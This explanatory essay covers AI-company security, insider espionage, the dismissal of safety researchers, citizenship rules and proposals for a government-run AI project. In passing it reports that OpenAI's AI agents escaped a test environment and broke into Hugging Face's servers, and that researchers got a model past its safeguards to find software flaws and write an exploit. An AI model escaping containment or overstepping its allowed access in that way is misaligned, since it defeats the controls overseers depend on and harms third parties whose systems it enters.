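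Google noticed a new upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched its records of his network activity and found evidence of the earlier uploads, which had gone unexamined for more than a year.

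In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The argument failed, but companies still have a legal reason to compartmentalize information, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

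### The device behind the television

On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with governments there. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to use the room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

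Prosecutors allege that on October 5 Alfozan entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere that day and found his wallet and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). He is presumed innocent. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that in early December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors wanted a judge to revoke, and that his lawyer said he was complying with its terms.

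If the allegations are true, OpenAI's compartments partly worked, because the accused would have had less reason to bug the executives' room if he could have read their plans on a screen. But he also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. Loose permissions are much more dangerous when an AI assistant can search everything an employee is allowed to read.

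### Years of warnings

OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff took their concerns to top executives and the board. OpenAI stored most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

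OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Its actions suggest that it eventually took the criticism seriously. According to one source, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

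Two other employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not testing its models securely enough. Executives told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

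These employees wanted tighter security, and some of them probably also wanted more freedom to speak about risks. The two aims conflict when a rule meant to stop spies from taking the company's algorithms also stops researchers from asking outside experts for their opinions.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organizations, examine some of its internal records. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the company's safety program.

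OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details.

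The three answered on October 8 with an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and with posts on X:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company intellectual property |
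| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also denied leaking material for a September article in *The Information* about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

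Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI may have proof of serious breaches that it can't describe without revealing more secrets or risking a lawsuit. It also has a fair point that a company must be able to decide what an auditor sees, or any employee could give away its secrets and call it safety work. But if the policies were still changing during the investigation, as Korbak and colleagues wrote, a researcher could break one in good faith, and a manager could choose whom to punish.

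The three had fewer protections than a government employee who loses a clearance. Korbak said OpenAI told him its reason orally, without details, before a guard walked him out. American employers can usually dismiss people this way.

### When the danger is also the secret

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that humans can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it plans something harmful. Secrecy rules can get in the way of warnings in this kind of work. Suppose a new design makes a model more capable but harder to monitor. The design is then both a valuable trade secret and a concern for the safety staff. A researcher can't explain the concern to anyone outside the project without revealing some of the secret, and a rival or a foreign government would find the same details useful.

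In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He had previously written to board members about weak security. By his account, he had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*, the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

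Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters exposed it. The next month, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding better protection for whistleblowers (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. New whistleblower laws could override some of these terms.

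### Do private compartments weaken a veto?

OpenAI's staff have shown they can force a decision. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within days, with a mostly new board. The staff all knew what had happened, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and they would have been almost impossible to replace. They also supported their chief executive, so managers had no reason to keep them apart.

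The July 2026 letter is closer to a protest against the work itself. It called for "pacing", meaning slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up, and 394 of its signers worked at OpenAI. OpenAI has only several thousand employees, so a far larger share of its staff signed than the 0.5 percent at Google's parent company who signed that year's letter about classified work. Compartments evidently did not stop these people from finding each other. But they could support a general slowdown without knowing any secret algorithm, and signing a letter is much easier than stopping work.

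Compartments would probably matter more if staff wanted to stop one particular model that few of them knew about. But members of a small compartment also have more leverage. If only 20 people understand a new training method, their employer can't easily replace five of them, and bringing in substitutes means telling more people the secret.

Fear of dismissal could keep staff from acting together against work they object to. Suppose, as an invented example, that six of 20 staff object to a project and five must refuse together to stop it. If each objector has a 90 percent chance of admitting it to the others, the chance that at least five speak up is 89 percent. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 50 percent, the figure falls to 11 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. The letter from the fired researchers does describe former colleagues as afraid to speak.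 This effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because staff can't see the evidence and have to guess which conversations are safe.

AI company staff still have freedoms that most people in secret government work lack. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so an engineer there can resign and start at a rival the next day. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some staff from working for rivals for up to a year. Breaking a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit rather than prison, but taking trade secrets can be a crime, as it was in Ding's case.

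Employees can also quit and speak publicly. NPR reported that an Anthropic researcher who resigned after the Hugging Face break-in drew lawmakers' attention by warning about where the technology was heading. Former employees can call a model dangerous, but confidentiality terms often keep them from publishing the test results that would let outsiders judge whether they are right.

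## Citizenship rules and the foreign-born AI workforce

Many people who build AI models at American companies are foreign citizens, and almost none of them can get a US security clearance. On June 12, 2026, a government order cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from the company's two newest models. A citizenship rule can strengthen a staff veto because managers have fewer people to hire as replacements, but it also lets a government remove a large group of staff at once without examining any of them.

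### Who can get a clearance

President Clinton's 1995 order on access to classified information lets agencies clear only US citizens. The main exception is "limited access" for foreign employees with special expertise. The agency needs a compelling reason to grant it, and it covers only a specific program or contract. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their own country, so a British engineer might see something useful but a Chinese engineer would see practically nothing. For contractors' employees, the Pentagon also caps this access at Secret and excludes intelligence and nuclear weapons data.

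A green card does not satisfy the citizenship rule. Permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and people born in India or China often wait years for the green card itself. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the rule would exclude a significant portion of the AI experts in America if the government needed their help in a crisis.

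Americans who hold a second citizenship can get a clearance. Under SEAD 4, the government's standard for clearances, adjudicators look for a conflict with US interests or an attempt to hide the foreign tie, such as by not declaring a passport. Foreign relatives are often the bigger obstacle. The adjudicator considers how close the applicant is to them, what they do and which country they live in. A mother in Toronto will rarely matter, but a brother at a Chinese military institute could lead to a denial. Applicants can respond by citing their own long and deep ties to the United States.

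### How many AI researchers are foreign

No public count shows how many staff at frontier AI companies are foreign citizens. The available figures mostly measure where people were born or studied, which is a poor guide to their citizenship.

The most cited figure on the foreign-born AI workforce combines birth and education. It comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel. The research group MacroPolo instead used the country of a person's first degree. Senator Martin Heinrich gave a figure for doctoral students at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). *The New York Times* reported on the first researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence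 Lab.

| What the figure measures | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth or education abroad | Leading AI researchers in the US, July 2023 | About 70% |
| Country of first degree | Leading authors at the NeurIPS 2022 conference who worked at US institutions | 38% China, 37% US |
| International student status, a rough guide to citizenship | People earning US doctorates in computer science, cited in 2025 | 60% |
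| Country of birth | 11 researchers Meta named in June 2025 | All born abroad, 7 of them in China |

Khawam and Schnabel also cite a 38 percent figure from MacroPolo, but apply it to everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences. They may have mixed up two groups.

The 70 percent figure probably overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. It includes researchers born in Beijing who have since become American and researchers born in Boston who studied in Beijing, though both can apply for a clearance. But a count based on education would miss a Canadian who grew up and studied in California and can't apply without becoming a citizen.

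### Deemed exports and control plans

Export rules restrict much more of the work at private companies than security clearances do, because they cover unclassified technology with military uses as well as government secrets. If a company in San Jose shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese citizen on its staff there, the law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a license. Green-card holders and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons under these rules, although clearances are generally limited to US citizens.

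Companies manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A semiconductor firm might keep controlled designs on a separate server, screen the people who can open them and log each time someone does.

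This is harder with an AI model because it can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive controlled information, and nobody may know until the answer appears. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want AI companies to log what staff type into internal models and how the models respond. Such logs would help catch thieves, but they would also give managers a record of any employee who used the company's model to draft a protest letter.

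### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

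At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order that required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

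The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license. Officials had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. The law also exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model and says it could also apply to foreign staff at Anthropic's customers.

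Inside Anthropic, managers' explanations changed several times, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by NDTV. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" There was no report that staff refused to work or that the company dismissed anyone.

Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. The Commerce Department said in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, "including deemed export" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

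The problem the government wanted to fix had little to do with nationality, since an American could type the same prompt. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the *Financial Times* that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose. The order did not cover OpenAI's comparable models, which led some people to suspect retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The administration denied any connection.

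*The Information* reported that officials had also considered earlier whether to bar foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but that companies had talked them out of putting this in an executive order in early June. Such a rule might do the companies enormous damage. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that so many foreigners work on these models that a general ban could make developing them illegal.

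### Vetting by level of access

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to judge foreign staff by their contacts and conduct, and to check them more closely the more damage they could do. Their proposal has three levels:

| Access | Vetting |
| --- | --- |
| Most jobs | Check immigration status and government watch lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for weapons and hacking abilities | Also review "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with their citizens |
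| Moving raw model weights or disabling safeguards | Also apply standards adapted from SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The middle level is adapted from the rules for weapons technology, which already allow some companies to screen employees this way instead of judging them by nationality alone. But a Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and calls them every week has both regular travel and continuing contact. A strict reading of the test would exclude most Chinese staff with families in China, while a loose reading would add little to the basic check.

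Some people would still need licenses. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions exist for citizens of some partner countries, but not for Chinese citizens. For weapons data, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens, so Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep Chinese employees out of tests of whether a model will reveal weapons information.

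Employment law makes vetting harder too. California gives job applicants the right to see an investigator's report on them, which makes companies reluctant to commission checks for foreign influence. Employers also can't simply hire only citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens.

The government could do the sensitive checks itself and send the company only a recommendation, an arrangement that a June 2026 presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) may allow. This would protect intelligence sources, but an engineer could lose access without anyone at the company knowing why, and a manager who wanted to remove an employee for raising objections could blame the checks.

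### The case for keeping people out

In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratories. They wrote that the Energy Department had approved as many as 3,200 for access in recent years, not counting green-card holders (The Washington Times, 2026). In June, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee cited about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs in fiscal 2025 (IANS, *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*, 2026).

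The senators argued that better vetting would not solve the problem, because screeners may be unable to tell who belongs to the Communist Party, and the Chinese state can pressure even a researcher who has no ties to it. This is a serious argument, since vetting examines a person's past and the pressure may come later. But it applies almost as well to naturalized Americans with parents in China, whom the senators did not propose to exclude.

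Paul Dabbar, who oversaw science at the Energy Department in the first Trump administration, told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in February 2025 that Chinese nationals at the department's national laboratories had stolen inventions and recruited colleagues. He suggested extending the three nuclear weapons laboratories' existing ban on nationals of adversary countries to all 17 national laboratories. A bill to do so stalled in the Senate. A House version followed in August 2026, covering citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

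Recent AI cases only partly support this argument. Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, is a Chinese national. But Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is Saudi, so a ban on those five nationalities would not have excluded him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The spies Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were American citizens, and Klaus Fuchs became a British citizen in 1942, before he went to Los Alamos.

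### Wen Ho Lee and the China Initiative

Opponents of excluding foreign nationals point to what the United States would have lost by doing so in the past. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States went to war. They also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who helped build China's missile program after the US deported him in 1955.

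They also point out that investigators have often suspected the wrong people. Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos, was born in Taiwan and had been a US citizen since 1974. Investigators suspected him of giving China the design of the W88, an advanced nuclear warhead. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and a grand jury indicted him that December on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologized to him and criticized the government's treatment of him.

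Lee had improperly copied weapons codes onto portable tapes, several of which are still missing. But his citizenship had not protected him from suspicion, which many Asian Americans attributed to his ancestry. While he was in jail, Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the weapons laboratories, in protest at how the laboratories treated people rather than at the weapons. Los Alamos reported fewer Asian applicants, but weapons work continued.

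The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, repeated some of these mistakes on a larger scale. In late 2021, *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with 148 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Many of the academic defendants faced charges of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a naturalized American at MIT. But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of lying about his Chinese ties.

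When the department ended the program, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said that he had found no biased decisions but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

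Leaving is much harder than considering it, and fears of a mass departure look exaggerated so far. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. However, a ban on using frontier models would give AI researchers a much stronger reason to leave than the China Initiative did.

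### Fewer replacements and faster removals

In the earlier illustration, a project has 20 engineers, each refuses with probability 0.3, and 5 refusals stop the work. With five substitutes ready, stopping the work takes 10 refusals, and the chance of a veto is about 5 percent. If a citizenship rule disqualifies two of the substitutes, stopping it takes only 8 refusals, and the chance rises to 23 percent. Citizens already on a secret AI project would benefit most from such a shortage of substitutes, because so much of the outside talent is foreign.

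Foreign staff are in a weaker position to refuse. An engineer on the common H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Suppose 8 of the 20 engineers are foreign and this lowers each one's probability of refusing from 0.3 to 0.1. With no substitutes available, the chance of a veto falls from 76 percent to 46 percent, even if no one is removed.

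If the government excluded those 8 engineers, and managers replaced them with 8 citizens who would never refuse, the chance would fall to about 28 percent. But if managers found fewer than 4 replacements, at least 5 of the 20 posts would be empty, and the exclusion would stop the project just as a strike would. Foreign staff at AI companies therefore have some protection because there are so many of them. A government that wanted to break a refusal would do better to exclude a few nationalities, or to license the foreigners it trusted and leave the others waiting. The law allows it to decide case by case, and an objector whose license never arrived would find it very hard to prove why.

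The June order was a clumsy way to control staff because it also took the models away from customers. A narrower order covering only employees' access would keep the models on sale. It would have far fewer drawbacks for the government, and the company's managers might not fight it as hard.

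## Proposals for a cleared, government-run AI project

Since 2024, several writers and a commission that advises Congress have proposed moving the most advanced AI research into one project that the US government would run or closely supervise. Researchers would face far stricter vetting than AI companies use now, and under most of the proposals they would work in guarded buildings under surveillance. If the leading companies merged into the project, a researcher who refused to take part would have no American rival to join. By early December 2026 nobody had announced such a project, although the government had taken up some of the ideas.

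### What the proposals ask of staff

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him as a researcher. He predicted that a government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task as well as people, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge into it more or less voluntarily. He thought the researchers might stay on company payrolls, much as Boeing's engineers do when they build aircraft for the Pentagon, but a core team of a few hundred would move to a secure site.

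In an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected staff to face clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, "rigid information siloing" and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Everyone would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, and several people would have to approve before anyone ran any code. He counted the power to imprison leakers among the government's advantages over a company. He did not explain whether staff would be less free to leave the building, the country or the job, so it is unclear whether they could resign.

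In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies and a "DX" rating, which puts a program's orders ahead of nearly all others. They did not mention vetting. Officials could use the rating to make a company serve the project first, but not to make an engineer work on it, because the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rating, exempts employment contracts.

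Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, go into much more detail about people. They run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They want investigators to monitor researchers' communications, inspect their personal phones and laptops, and check where they have traveled and where their relatives live. Because many of the best researchers are foreign, Harris and Harris would greatly expand the limited access the government already grants to some non-citizens. They consider ordinary Top Secret vetting too slow and would use private investigators instead.

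Harris and Harris also want an executive order that lets AI companies hire and dismiss people based on these checks without fear of wrongful termination lawsuits. The order would make it easier to remove spies, but it would also protect a manager who used a background check as an excuse to dismiss an objector. The published text redacts most of their recommendations for researchers who fail the checks.

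Harris and Harris doubt that surveillance and a remote site would put off the best researchers, many of whom see the work as a calling. If they are right, the project would select for people who believe in its purpose even before vetting began.

Other groups grade security by the attacker a company needs to stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with stricter personnel measures at higher levels. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and national security leaders, are working on a standard for the fifth level that covers insiders as well as hackers. A company could meet that standard while remaining private.

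Vetting a core team of a few hundred researchers would be a small job by historical standards. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000, and warns that a standard background check can take months or even years. The government could process the core team's checks first.

### The Genesis Mission and NSPM-11

The Genesis Mission is a very different kind of program from the Manhattan Project, to which President Trump compared it when he launched it in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), his order, directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Outside researchers may use the platform if they pass "the highest standards of vetting", which the order leaves the department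 to define.

The program has grown quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Accenture and AMD among the early partners. The department later announced partner commitments worth more than $800 million. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were taking part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

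Partners' employees keep their jobs and can avoid Genesis work to the extent their managers allow. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons will work on classified AI development, and this part of Genesis is closer to what Aschenbrenner envisioned.

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Three of its provisions affect the leverage of technical staff:

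- Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military depends on, or change it significantly without approval.
- Agencies should offer "willing" AI companies help with security, including personnel vetting.
- Officials should start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems when needed.

The first provision makes the Pentagon's position with Claude a general rule. Staff who persuaded their managers could withhold the next model but not switch off the one in use. Trump also told agencies to bring in models from several vendors, which makes withholding less effective. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly resist these policies, but the rule allows exceptions of up to a year, so a supplier that the military badly needs would keep some bargaining power.

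Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* emphasizes that the offer of vetting help is voluntary. A company that accepted the offer could learn things about its staff that no private background check would find.

The reserve could in principle replace people who refuse to work. It would probably not be very effective at breaking a strike, though, because most people with the right skills work at the same few companies and share colleagues, and perhaps opinions, with the people they would replace.

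### Clearances for code-breaking research

On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive work on breaking encryption at AI companies and to demand a first look at any significant findings (Reuters text in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request.

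The agency has a serious reason for concern. A few days earlier, it and technology companies had announced that at least one important encryption protocol was weaker than experts had believed. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

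It isn't clear whether the NSA intends a formal clearance rule, or how it would enforce one. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it excludes basic research with no clear link to national security. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even when a private person works it out alone. Congress has passed no similar law for encryption, though the NSA may not need one while the companies cooperate.

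Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes the restrictions, arguing in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that researchers need to find weaknesses so that others can fix them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. According to one source, the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

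The pause frustrated researchers at the companies. The government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. They would be worse off than the foreign staff under the license order of June 2026, who lost access only to a product. Three companies stopped a whole line of research within about two months because their executives agreed to a request, which is more than any staff petition has achieved.

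### Moving from a company to the project

The table shows what would change for an engineer at a California AI company who joined a merged, cleared project, assuming current US law still applied.

| | At the company | On the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resigning | Can usually leave at any time | A civilian can still leave, but must keep the secrets for life |
| Stopping work together | The law protects some joint action over working conditions | A crime for federal employees, though not for contractors' staff |
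| Talking to colleagues | Company rules apply | Need-to-know applies, and officials may monitor every message |
| Speaking in public | Risks dismissal or a lawsuit | Needs official review first; disclosing secrets can mean prison |
| Joining a rival | Usually allowed | No rival in the US if all the leading companies have merged |
| Being forced out | Can look for similar work elsewhere | Without a clearance, may have to leave the field |

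The ban on strikes could matter more than any of the secrecy rules. Federal employees who strike can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year and a day. In August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. The controllers had rare skills and thought the government couldn't manage without them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who didn't strike kept much of the traffic moving, although rebuilding the workforce took years.

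The federal ban on strikes by government employees does not cover contractors' employees, so staff at a project built on Aschenbrenner's Boeing model could stop work together without committing a crime. They might still lose their jobs, because labor law protects joint action over pay and conditions much more clearly than a refusal to work based on how a customer will use the product.

Public speech would become riskier even for people who disclosed no secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to give up his earnings from a book about the Vietnam War because he had not submitted it for review. The government had not claimed in court that the book contained classified information. A former project researcher who wanted to warn the public would first have to show the warning to the officials he or she was criticizing, or to their colleagues.

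Researchers would also have to report close and continuing ties with foreign citizens, as cleared people already must. In AI research, that could mean reporting a former roommate or half of a former team. These reports are a reasonable precaution against spies, but they would also give officials a good record of whom each researcher talks to.

Harris and Harris want the project's data centers far from cities, for example in the Midwest. Unlike California, many states enforce noncompete agreements within limits, so a researcher who moved away could lose California's protection just as the number of competitors was shrinking.

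### Who may warn whom

Cleared and uncleared staff both have legal protection when they report wrongdoing, but the protections cover different kinds of warnings. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who manage serious safety risks as part of their job at frontier AI companies. They may tell the state attorney general, federal officials or certain managers that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer who wanted to warn about a lawful but terrible use of a model by the Pentagon would need protection from another law.

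Protection for federal employees depends on their agency. Most may publicly disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety if the information is not classified and no other law forbids it. They must take classified evidence to an inspector general or another approved official. Under a separate procedure, staff of the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies can bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head should then pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress within a week.

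That procedure can fail when the complaint is about the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received the complaint only after the inspector general told them it existed and a public dispute followed.

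Most conscientious objections would not qualify as an urgent concern, because the legal definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". Szilard's 1945 petition asked the president not to use a lawful weapon in a particular way. A cleared researcher with a similar objection today could send it up the chain of command, but whistleblower law would offer little help.

Federal law also forbids officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure. But the employee has to prove the retaliation to other officials, and *Egan* gives judges little power to review their decision. Employees of most government contractors can sue over other kinds of retaliation if the agency rejects their complaint or takes more than 210 days to decide it, but those working for an intelligence agency's contractor cannot. A researcher would therefore be better protected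 if the Energy Department ran the project, as Harris and Harris expect, than if the NSA did.

A cleared project might make it easier for researchers to report concerns than it is at a private company. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had got into trouble over what they told outsiders or read inside the company. On a government project, a researcher could give an inspector general every technical detail without breaking the secrecy rules. Harris and Harris also want explicit whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems and an oversight team that talks to researchers directly. According to their interviews, some AI companies currently try to stop technical staff from talking to the government at all.

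### If AI does the work

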